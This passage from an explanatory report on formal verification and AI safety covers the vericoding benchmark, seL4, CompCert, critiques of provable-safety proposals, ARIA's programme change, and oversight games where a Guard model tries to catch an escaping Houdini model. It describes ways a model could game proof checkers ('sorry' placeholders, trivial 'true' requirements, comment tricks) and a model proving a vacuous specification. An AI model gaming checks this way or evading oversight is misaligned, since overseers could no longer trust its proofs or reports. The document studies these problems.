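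The researchers then proved one of the 32 programs, the binary adder, correct. They rewrote it by hand in Dafny and added the annotations that Dafny needs, and Dafny confirmed that the result always equals ordinary addition. The Dafny code accepts only inputs of exactly ten bits, although Michaud and colleagues wrote that the proof covers any binary numbers and Tegmark said in a talk that it covers "any numbers whatsoever". There are about a million possible pairs of ten-bit inputs, so a computer could have established the same result by testing them all. The proof did show that a route from a network to verified code exists.

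### What the vericoding benchmark asks for

In the 2025 experiment, Bursuc and colleagues skipped the step of reading a network. They gave language models a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof. The largest earlier verification benchmarks had fewer than 1,000 examples, and this one has 12,504 specifications. Of the 12,504, 3,029 are in Dafny and 2,334 are in Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust, which programmers often choose for security-critical software. The other 7,141 are in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. After automatic checks, 10,868 tasks remained.

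The tasks come from programming challenges, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. The team also wrote tasks on the arithmetic with very large numbers that cryptography relies on. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another.

Each task is a file with gaps that the model must fill with a program, any helper functions and a proof. One file defines which binary strings are valid and what number each represents. It requires the program to return, for any two valid strings, a valid string whose value is the sum of theirs. Unlike the 2024 proof, this specification sets no limit on the strings' length.

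A script puts the model's text into the file and runs the language's proof checker. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for up to five attempts in total, or ten for the large-number tasks. The model may change the program between attempts to make the proof easier. The team used nine commercially available or open models without further training.

A checker will accept some files that prove nothing. Lean, for example, lets people write the placeholder "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. A model could also replace a requirement with "true", which every program satisfies. The script therefore rejects answers that contain such placeholders and stops the model from editing the specification. The team also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but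 no model tried this.

Some specifications spell out a method for computing the answer, which a model can copy. The team hid part of this information in Dafny and Verus, but this only partly solved the problem. They concluded that people who write specifications have to avoid including such methods.

### Checking the headline figures

Tegmark reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These match the paper, but each is the share of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved. The best single model did considerably worse.

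| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus (Rust) | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Pooling is a reasonable way to use the models because the checker rejects wrong answers and a user can keep any proof that passes. But it takes up to 45 attempts on most tasks, and the pooled figure is not the success rate of any one system.

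The Lean figure also leaves out 4,006 tasks from an earlier collection, because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. At least one model solved each of 41.8% of those tasks.

The rise from 68% to 96% comes from DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs for which the model only has to supply the annotations that Dafny needs to verify them. The 68% came from one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96% pools several models. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. The fairer comparison is therefore 68% to 89%, and the failure rate still fell from about a third to about a tenth.

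Even that gain may partly have other causes. The 2025 runs allowed answers twice as long. DafnyBench also includes programs from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

### Why the languages differ

In Dafny, the SMT solver does much of the proving, and the model supplies hints, especially loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant might be that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. Dafny's integers also have no size limit.

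Verus also uses a solver, but Rust programs use fixed-size numbers. A 32-bit signed integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so a proof about addition must also show that the total never passes that limit. Bursuc and colleagues add that models have seen fewer examples of Verus, which is newer, and that their machine translations often handled its two kinds of number badly.

In Lean, the model has to supply more of the proof itself. A person working in Lean sees what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models got feedback only after each full attempt. The researchers think training is probably the main reason for the low score, because models' training in Lean has mostly involved mathematical theorems rather than programs.

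The choice of tasks also lowers the Lean figure. About a quarter of the Lean tasks use a recently added feature for specifying NumPy functions, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Without those tasks, the pooled Lean rate would be about 33%.

These reasons concern how easy a proof is to produce, but the easier proofs also require more trust. The models did best in Dafny, whose users have to trust its solver, and worst in Lean, where a small checker verifies each proof.

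### What a success rate leaves out

A successful program meets its formal specification, but the specification may not match what its author wanted. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful answers for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so about a quarter of the proofs did not establish what the original task required. Most of these problems were in Verus and Lean.

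One Lean specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, requires only that the output have the right length, so a program that returns the right number of zeros would pass. In another Lean task, the program was supposed to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input and appears once in the output. An empty output satisfies this condition because both halves are false for every number. A model returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification. The task file included an example with the expected answer, and running the program on it would have exposed the error, so ordinary tests remain useful even for proven code.

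Adding a plain-English description of the task also didn't improve the models' results on the one set of tasks where the researchers tried it. A model can apparently pass by working from the formal text alone, regardless of what the author intended.

AI is less reliable at writing the specifications themselves. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* covered VERINA, a Lean benchmark that tests specifications, code and proofs separately. It reported that the best model at the time wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks, sound and complete specifications for 51.0% and successful proofs for 3.6%. The 51.0% is not a failure of Tegmark's design, which leaves specifications to people, but it matters because people would need AI's help with long ones.

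The vericoding benchmark also omits large programs. Most of its tasks ask for a single function, and a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines. The models succeeded less often as solutions got longer. They usually wrote the program easily but got stuck on the proof.

A guarantee for a whole system requires a proof of every function. If AI had an independent 82% chance of proving each function in a 20-function system, it would prove all 20 only about 2% of the time. People could prove the three or four left over on average, so AI would still save most of the work. The proofs also have to fit together, because each function's specification must be strong enough to support the proofs of the functions that call it.

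Results from larger projects are similar. APE-Bench I builds its tasks from real changes to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that models perform strongly on the benchmark's small local edits but substantially worse on complex proof work.

### Production code in 2026

Researchers have since turned from isolated functions to software in use. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, still uses the vericoding benchmark as its main broad test, but adds Dalek Bench, where a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code base. This is closer to an engineer's job because the model has to work with definitions and proofs that other people wrote.

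In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe a pipeline for verifying cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Their tools translate the production Rust code into Lean and connect it to formal specifications of the mathematics. The AI systems Aristotle and Aleph then write the proofs, and Lean checks each one. They conclude that a mistake by the AI cannot make a false proof pass. However, a mistake in the translation from Rust or in the specifications could still make a valid proof irrelevant.

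Microsoft uses a similar method in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announced verified code for SHA-3, a standard for computing digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that quantum computers should not be able to break. AI agents write some of the proofs.

The clearest estimate of time saved comes from slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. They describe an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains. A borrow checker stops programs from misusing references to data. The proof took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, which makes it about four to five times faster. Nobody did the same proof without AI, so the speedup is also an estimate.

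In all of these projects, people chose the target, prepared the specifications and stepped in when the AI got stuck. The projects are good evidence that AI speeds up expert verification, but they do not provide a success rate that can be compared with the benchmark's.

### Verifying Signal

In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark said that his team was verifying Signal, which would become "the first ever formally verified messaging app". The public project, Signal Shot, began in Paris on 20 April 2026. *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), by Cryspen, which co-hosted the event, describes the project as a challenge to the community to verify the Signal protocol and app. Slides from Lean FRO describe a somewhat narrower target, the protocol and its Rust implementation. They list Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation as partners.

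Tegmark and colleagues from the foundation set out the stages in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026). One team of contributors uses a mathematical model of an attacker to prove security properties of the protocols, such as the exchange in which two phones agree on their first secret key. Another translates Signal's Rust functions into Lean and proves that each computes what it should. Later stages connect the two sets of proofs, then cover how the app manages conversations and how the protocols work together.

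The link between protocols and functions is essential because security requires both a protocol without flaws and functions that implement it correctly. Most of this work was still to be done at the launch, and the slides included a call for volunteers to help "fill out specs and proofs". People write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, Lean checks them, and people check that the proofs are readable and easy to maintain.

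Work started earlier on one component, a Rust library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal uses to agree on keys. The Tor anonymity network also uses the library, according to the Beneficial AI Foundation. The foundation's *Curve25519-dalek* covers the Lean version of the proofs and tracks each function from draft specification to finished proof. The project is limited to selected functions in one configuration of the library, and its engineers sometimes alter the Rust code so that the translation tool can handle it.

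The foundation also says users must still trust Lean's checker, the translation from Rust, the specifications, and the descriptions of outside code that the library calls.

The words "first ever" need qualification. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) presents an automated analysis of a model of Signal's protocol under an active attacker, and its author had analysed a similar model with another tool in 2016. Both analyses cover an abstract description of the protocol, not the code that runs on a phone. If Signal Shot succeeds, its contribution will be to connect the two. It was still recruiting in the summer of 2026. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* says that the project is funding proof work and that the company, where Klaus and her co-authors work, planned to take part.

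### Can a network write down what it knows?

Human programmers wrote Signal's code, and programmers know how to solve most of the benchmark's tasks. Tegmark's larger plan, in which networks write out what they have learned as verified code, also covers things that nobody knows how to program.

Tegmark conjectures that the share of a system's knowledge that can be extracted as programs grows with its intelligence. In support, he notes that cats cannot code, while people can write down a modest share of what they know as programs.

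Cats and people are only two examples, and people also have language and a long tradition of teaching one another to program. Human intelligence has not made all human knowledge easy to export. For example, almost everyone can recognise a friend's face, but nobody can write down the rules they use to do it.

Neither MIT experiment tests the conjecture. In the 2024 experiment, a separate algorithm did the extracting, and the networks were tiny. In the 2025 experiment, the models wrote code to meet someone else's specification, which did not require them to examine what they had learned. Michaud and colleagues listed transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as a next step. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites their study, is about attention, one of the main components of a transformer.

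A direct test would use a task where neural networks far outperform conventional software, such as translation. Models of increasing ability would each write an ordinary program for the task, and researchers would compare each program's score with the model's own. If a model translated 90% of test sentences acceptably and its program translated 30%, the extracted share would be a third. If the conjecture is right, this share should rise with ability. An improvement in the programs' scores would not be enough to confirm it, because the models' own scores would rise too.

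The test would also need to limit the size of the programs. Otherwise, a model could write a program that just contains a network's parameters in a table, which would be no easier to verify than the network.

A proof also needs a specification, so even a high extracted share would not be enough. Tegmark's example is an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. Engineers can state the required position and speed exactly, but nobody has a comparably exact definition of a good translation.

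### Objections about weights and competitiveness

Hatfield-Dodds first points out that even a small model has a few billion parameters, or weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also rejects the common shortcut of treating the weights as exact real numbers. Computers store them with limited precision and round after each operation, so on most machines 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly different from 0.3. Billions of such roundings add up, so a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the machine that runs the model.

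Tegmark's plan avoids verifying the weights because they are intractable. In the earlier talk, Tegmark predicted that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model would store facts and only a small part would hold the algorithms. Researchers could then separate the two and prove things about the algorithms alone. His group has found a map of the world inside Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

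That finding shows that networks store facts, but not that the facts can be cleanly separated from the algorithms. The facts can matter for safety too, since a program that looks up drug doses may have a flawless proof and still harm a patient if one entry in its table is wrong.

The second objection is commercial. Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit software will not beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. He is happy to use software where it works better, and he broadly supports having AI write verified tools. Tegmark replies that neural networks lose their advantage once training ends, and that people could cure diseases and travel to the stars with controllable tools.

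The experiments provide little evidence about tasks where machine learning has the advantage, because the 2024 tasks all have known conventional solutions and the 2025 tasks are largely programming exercises and standard library functions. Faster proofs make verified software cheaper, which helps where conventional software already works, but they do not make it better at tasks such as translation.

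Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI would stay a tool. Once a company releases an AI tool, someone can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, has a robot carry that out, and repeats. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would run the loop only if it came with a proof, so their design could block it. But the proof would need a specification that covers whatever the robot might do, and nobody knows how to write one for a general-purpose robot.

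## What proofs have guaranteed in working systems

Engineers already run some systems on software with machine-checked proofs. These proofs have worked well in practice, within limits that the engineers usually state. The dispute is about whether the same method can be extended to drones, laboratories and AI systems that act in the world.

### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs out of one another's memory, and a microkernel does little else. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues described a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. They proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. According to seL4's developers, the proof also rules out many common errors in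 C programs, such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the space reserved for its data.

Later proofs cover security properties, including secrecy between programs. On some processors they also reach down to the binary code that the machine runs, so users there need not trust the compiler, the program that translates the C code. The developers list what users still have to take on trust in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

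| Part of the system | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Assembly code (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | It is correct |
| Boot code (about 1,200 lines) | It loads the kernel and leaves it in the right starting state |
| Devices that write directly to memory | There are none, or they behave |
| Information leaks (secrecy proof only) | The model includes every channel through which information can escape |

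The developers acknowledge that the assumption about leaks is false. One program can get information about another by measuring how long an operation takes, and the model leaves out such timing channels. The secrecy theorem is still true, but it covers only the channels in the model. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause problems.

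seL4 has also faced attackers. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, red teams (people who play the attacker) tried to break into real vehicles. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, verified components such as seL4 held up under sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. This is not an outsider's verdict, because Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads the agency that funds Ammann's programme. The red teams were also human, so their failure is only weak evidence about a superintelligent attacker.

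CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, has a different kind of proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) states the theorem that if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the original. Undefined behaviour means an operation to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem does not cover programs that do this. If a program uses the wrong formula for a drug dose, the compiled code will use the same wrong formula.

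The designers of TELEPERM XS, a platform for safety systems in nuclear plants, compile their code with CompCert and avoid its unproved extensions. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), studies that tested compilers on randomly generated programs found a bug rate in CompCert orders of magnitude lower than in ordinary compilers. These tests are better evidence for the value of proof than the theorem alone because they ran the whole compiler, including its unproved parts.

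Those parts, listed in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), include the front end, which converts ordinary C into CompCert's formal version of it, and a late step that expands some shorthand into assembly code. They also include the formal description of C itself. If that description is wrong, CompCert may preserve a meaning the programmer never intended.

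### Where the faults were

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides what users must trust into formal models of components such as processors, components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proofs. Faults have turned up in more than one of these.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has to give consistent answers when messages go missing or, in two of them, when servers crash. The researchers read the code, disrupted the network and file system to see what broke, and compared the systems with one another. They found 16 bugs:

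| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not guarantee that a server would carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program |
| Unverified code connecting the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Proven protocols | 0 | |

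It is impressive that the researchers found no protocol bugs. They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for these bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems. The proofs had removed the kind of error they were meant to remove.

The eleven bugs in the connecting code arose because that code did not behave as the proofs assumed. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite a newer value with an old one, so a reader could see the reply to a request but not the request itself. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command in the name of the record it asked for, which made later requests return the wrong records.

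Fonseca and colleagues note that all three systems were prototypes and that 16 bugs is a small sample to generalise from. They also looked mainly at source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. The faulty interface components were typically a few hundred lines long, and a testing toolkit that focused on them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Ordinary testing therefore works well alongside proof, because engineers can aim it at the small part of the system that the proof does not cover.

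AI-written proofs fail in similar places. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs that check the answers of other, untrusted programs. Independent reviewers found defects that the agents' own tests had missed, both in the specifications and in code that the proofs assumed to be correct. They also found defects in the published standards behind the specifications, and a spurious proof at a boundary between components. No human had read the code that parsed the input files, although users had to trust it. The project built two checkers for each file format, so that a mistake in one would show up as a disagreement between them.

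A system whose only bugs are in a few hundred lines of connecting code is a great improvement for most users. It is less reassuring for Tegmark and Omohundro, who want protection from an adversary that looks for those bugs. They would have to extend the proofs until the only remaining assumptions are about the hardware and its surroundings.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs cannot go much further than that. His 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* starts from the premise that proofs are about systems of symbols, not engineered devices. He knows of no physical system in use with a proof that it will behave safely in the world. He thinks examples would be easy to find if such proofs were remotely practical, because they would be worth a great deal of money.

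His main example is Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. This did not guarantee a safe landing, since a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have destroyed the spacecraft while the software worked as designed.

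Dickson puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about 50%, and software's share of the failure risk at about 20%. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only to about 40%. This calculation is rough, since an average over all Mars missions is a poor guide to the risk of a recent one, but it shows that a software proof would not address most of the risk.

Autonomous vehicles are a closer comparison, because they rely heavily on machine learning and their developers have strong reasons to prevent crashes. Engineers do use formal verification on them, but they verify the car's simplified model of the road. Suppose they prove that a car always leaves enough room to stop behind any obstacle it detects. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If ice reduces its braking to 2 metres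 per second squared, it needs 100 metres. The proof is still valid, but it assumes dry-road braking. It also does not cover pedestrians the sensors miss.

The engineers could prove the stronger property by assuming the road is always icy. The car would then keep a 100-metre gap in city traffic, and few people would want to ride in it. Cautious assumptions can often replace an accurate model, but they make the system less useful.

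Dickson thinks the gravest threats from AI are much harder to model than a road. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation would be even harder to model, because nobody can know in advance where a chatbot's answer will end up, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone attaches the wrong caption.

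A perfect model would also need data about the starting conditions. In 2024, Google scientists mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 × 10^21 bytes, and the rest of the body would need more. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention this difficulty only in a footnote.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do much of the hard work. Dickson replies that AGI, by the usual definition, only matches human experts, who have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the necessary models. He expects major help to come only from superintelligence, which would be too late. This is his weakest objection, because it rests partly on what AI systems could do in 2024, and a million tireless copies of an expert may achieve what a scientific community cannot. But he is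 right that finding a proof is a different task from measuring a body, and AI's progress so far has been clearest on proofs.

He also doubts that anyone could check such a guarantee independently. A proof about a DNA synthesis machine describes a design, so the buyer still needs to know that the physical machine matches that design, down to its circuits, and has no hidden entry point. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot even inspect the machine it runs on. Ammann lists the same difficulty among her programme's open problems, because someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

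### How the advocates replied

Omohundro wrote that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the rarity of formal methods today is some evidence against them. But he expects both the need for them and the means of applying them to change quickly, as attackers become stronger and AI becomes better at mathematics.

He argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together already give physicists a complete description of everything in ordinary experience. Engineers also have formal models of their fields, and some chemists are now writing theirs in Lean.

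Other participants split over this. One thought the known laws would correctly predict the freezing point of water, given a computer of unlimited power. Another replied that scientists can't derive high-level facts that way in practice. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and choose them by looking at experiments. Someone who knew only the laws and had never seen water freeze could not work out the forms that ice takes under pressure.

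Both can be right. If they are, the physics gives little support to Omohundro's case, because a safety proof has to finish on a real computer and will therefore rest on the approximations.

His better argument, which he also used against the undecidability objection, is that engineers can design machines to be easy to verify. The chip industry provides some support. A commenter on the essay described a project that proved a division circuit correct in seven and a half hours of computing. The commenter also noted that chip makers still test complete designs by simulation, because whole chips are too complicated for these methods.

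Omohundro answered that chip designers already have arguments in their heads for why the whole chip works, and that AI could turn these into proofs. The proofs would reduce errors, and customers could check them without relying on the engineer's reputation. Another participant added that engineers need to prove a result only once and can then assume it in later proofs. Both points are sound for chips, which people design from known parts. But nobody designed the human body or the weather, so there is no designer's argument for AI to formalise.

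One commenter accepted part of Dickson's criticism of the more extreme claims but called the essay very uncharitable. The commenter said Dickson had constructed stronger versions of the proposals and attacked those, and had treated the 2024 framework as if it were the 2023 one. The complaint has some merit, because Dickson writes as though the advocates promise a failure rate of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Dickson mentions estimates of risk only to say that a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee.

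### Two different promises about DNA

The commenter's main example was DNA synthesis, where the two sides are often discussing different guarantees. Let Made(s) mean that the machine makes the sequence s. Its builders could try to prove either of these statements:

∀s: Made(s) → Safe(s)

∀s: Made(s) → s ∉ L

The upper statement is that everything the machine makes is safe for humans, while the lower one is only that it never makes a sequence on a list L of known dangerous sequences.

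Nobody can write down Safe(s). Hatfield-Dodds notes that about 40% of the RNA in people is still unexplained, and that scientists recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for unknown reasons. Calculating what a new sequence does would also require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. If the machine instead checks orders against a list, the proof only has to show that it runs the comparison on every order and that nothing else can start the synthesis.

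Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper proposes that AI systems that design biochemicals should withhold any design that is not "provably safe for humans". It requires only "a proof of safety" from synthesis machines, without specifying what that should prove. Hatfield-Dodds combines the two when he says the proposal requires the machines to verify that the DNA is safe for humans. He is wrong about the stage, but the paper does claim that designs can be proved safe for humans, which he finds absurd.

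The 2024 paper contains both promises. Dickson quotes its aim of keeping the risk of harmful applications below a conservative limit, which requires a model of harm. A list of pathogens is enough for the example quoted by the commenter who defended the paper, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens".

A proof that a machine cannot make any virus on a list of known ones would be useful. Dickson points out that today's machines come with no proof that they cannot make smallpox, and this would supply one. But it would not rule out the attack that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, in which terrorists use AGI to design a new virus, because the machine could meet its specification and still make a virus that is not on the list.

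Exact matching would also miss close relatives of listed pathogens. A genome of 30,000 letters has 90,000 variants that differ in one letter and about four billion that differ in two, and many of them could be just as dangerous. The rule would therefore need a measure of similarity, with a threshold set by biologists. If the threshold covered too many sequences, the machine would refuse harmless ones that vaccine researchers need. The guarantee would also apply to each machine separately, so it would not cover older machines without the check or what someone later assembles from several machines' output.

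Omohundro's list of approved sequences would block the new virus, but it would also block most new research.

### Attacks on hardware and sensors

Every version of the DNA rule assumes that the machine works as its proof describes, and seL4's proofs make the same assumption about hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to have solved this problem, and they list several parts of it among their challenges for other researchers.

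Tampering during manufacturing can make a chip behave differently from the hardware assumed in a software proof, even though the proof is still valid. In an attack reported in 2016, a tiny capacitor hidden in a chip stored a little charge each time the processor ran a rare instruction. Once charged, it opened a way past the chip's security. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest protecting the factory and tracking each chip after it leaves. They also want engineers to design chips that are easy to inspect, so that sensors are certain to detect changes above some size.

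Someone could also attack the sensors, for example by hacking a camera and replacing its picture. A door or drone that relied on the camera would then apply the correct rule to a false scene. The proposed remedies are cryptographic signatures and several sensors whose readings a computer can compare. A signature shows that a reading came from a particular camera, but not that the camera was looking at the real scene rather than a photograph.

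Comparing sensors works best against accidents. If three sensors each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three will fail together about one time in a million. An attacker can make them fail together, so the failures are no longer independent and the calculation doesn't hold. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore ask for a formal theory of how reliable combined sensor readings are, which does not yet exist in the form they need.

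They concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they aim for a network that stays safe when some devices are lost. They compare this to John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, but note that his parts failed at random, whereas theirs would face deliberate attack. They would also like some laboratories to destroy dangerous materials automatically when intruders break in. Nobody has built a network proven to stay safe when devices are lost, so the hardware half of the 2023 proposal has no record comparable to seL4's.

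### ARIA changes its aim

The 2024 framework has had one well-funded trial. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple directed, with £59 million. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

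Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team is writing safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid. Grid operators have avoided such systems because they lack guarantees. Another Oxford team uses probabilistic models to verify AI that manages business processes. Dickson considered these kinds of physical and social systems out of reach, although the teams were attempting narrow parts of them.

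In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have paid a non-profit to develop specialised AI for this work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each recent leading model had been more capable than he expected, so commercial progress would probably supply many of the abilities the project was meant to create. He therefore saw much less value in a dedicated team, and had thought ARIA would more likely than not select none. His new candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires, and a firewall could protect those connections.

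ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress in AI had disproved the idea that developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market. A guarded way of using AI reduces risk less if people can easily get the unguarded version. Existing projects on physical systems could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few of them. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

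Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million to open-source tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. It also sets aside, for now, the goal of an early international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, which she now considers less likely. The programme aims instead to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software.

ARIA changed course because AI moved faster than expected and the politics became harder, not because the world models failed. But the programme will now test the method first on software, where proofs already have a good record, and will produce less evidence on the question Dickson and Omohundro disagree on.

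World models remain part of the research. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. A specification in that language might limit the probability that an AI's action causes harm, compared with doing nothing. Monitors would check whether new observations still fit the model. She lists power grids, medical devices and transport among later applications. She writes that people will have to examine specifications and assumptions most carefully, because trust will depend mostly on them as AI takes over the proofs.

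She also leaves open how much the method depends on the AI being trustworthy. AI agents can help with proofs without being trusted blindly, but how much they help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". An agent that writes misleading specifications would give its human reviewers more work than before.

ARIA's most recent call for proposals, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

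## The games used to measure AI oversight

Where no proof is possible, people have to rely on oversight, and Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They looked for scaling laws, formulas that relate a system's performance to its size or general ability. Developers already have such laws for ordinary training, where language models make smaller prediction errors as they get more parameters, data and computing power. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites such trends that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

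### From win rates to ratings

In each game, one model plays the Guard, or overseer, and another plays the Houdini. Every model plays both roles against every model, including a copy of itself. With 14 models, this gives 14 × 14 = 196 win rates, each the share of games one Guard won against one Houdini.

Each model then gets two domain Elo scores per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because a model may be better at hiding than at finding. The Elo formula turns the gap between a Guard's score and a Houdini's into a predicted win rate. A computer searches for the 28 scores whose predictions best match the 196 observed rates. If p̂ is an observed rate and p the predicted one, the search maximises the sum, over all pairs, of

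p̂ log p + (1 − p̂) log(1 − p)

Each term is largest when the predicted win rate p equals the observed win rate p̂. If a Guard won 75% of its games against one Houdini, that result alone would put the Guard 191 points ahead, because the Elo formula converts a 191-point lead into a 75% chance of winning. But the same Guard also played 13 other Houdinis, so its final score is a compromise among all its results. Engels and colleagues repeated the fit on 200 random resamplings of the data to see how much the scores varied.

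This method treats skill in each role as a single number. If a Guard is unusually good at catching one particular Houdini, the fit spreads that advantage over all the Guard's opponents.

The last step is to plot domain Elo against general Elo for each game, with one point for each model's Guard score and one for its Houdini score. A line through the Guard points shows how much models improve at oversight as their general ability rises, and a line through the Houdini points shows how much they improve at escaping it.

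### The models that played

Chatbot Arena ratings served as general Elo. Engels and colleagues chose models to cover most of the range on that site:

| Developer | Models and their Chatbot Arena ratings |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o (1377) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (1356), Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (1310), Gemini 1.5 Flash (1271), Gemma 2 27B (1220), Gemma 2 9B (1192), Gemini Pro (1131) |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B (1255), Llama 3 70B (1207), Llama 3.1 8B (1176), Llama 3 8B (1152), Llama 3.2 3B (1103) |
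| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku (1236) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2 72B (1187) |

The strongest model is only 274 points above the weakest, so any prediction about a wider gap extends the fitted lines beyond the data. Google and Meta made 11 of the 14 models, and models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the data points on each graph are not fully independent.

Most of the experiments ran between 20 February and 20 April 2025. Developers may have updated some models during that time, but Engels and colleagues doubt that this changed the results much. Wargames and Debate had only 13 players each, because Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames and the service the researchers used to access Gemini Pro stopped offering it before they ran Debate.

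### A curve with a floor and a ceiling

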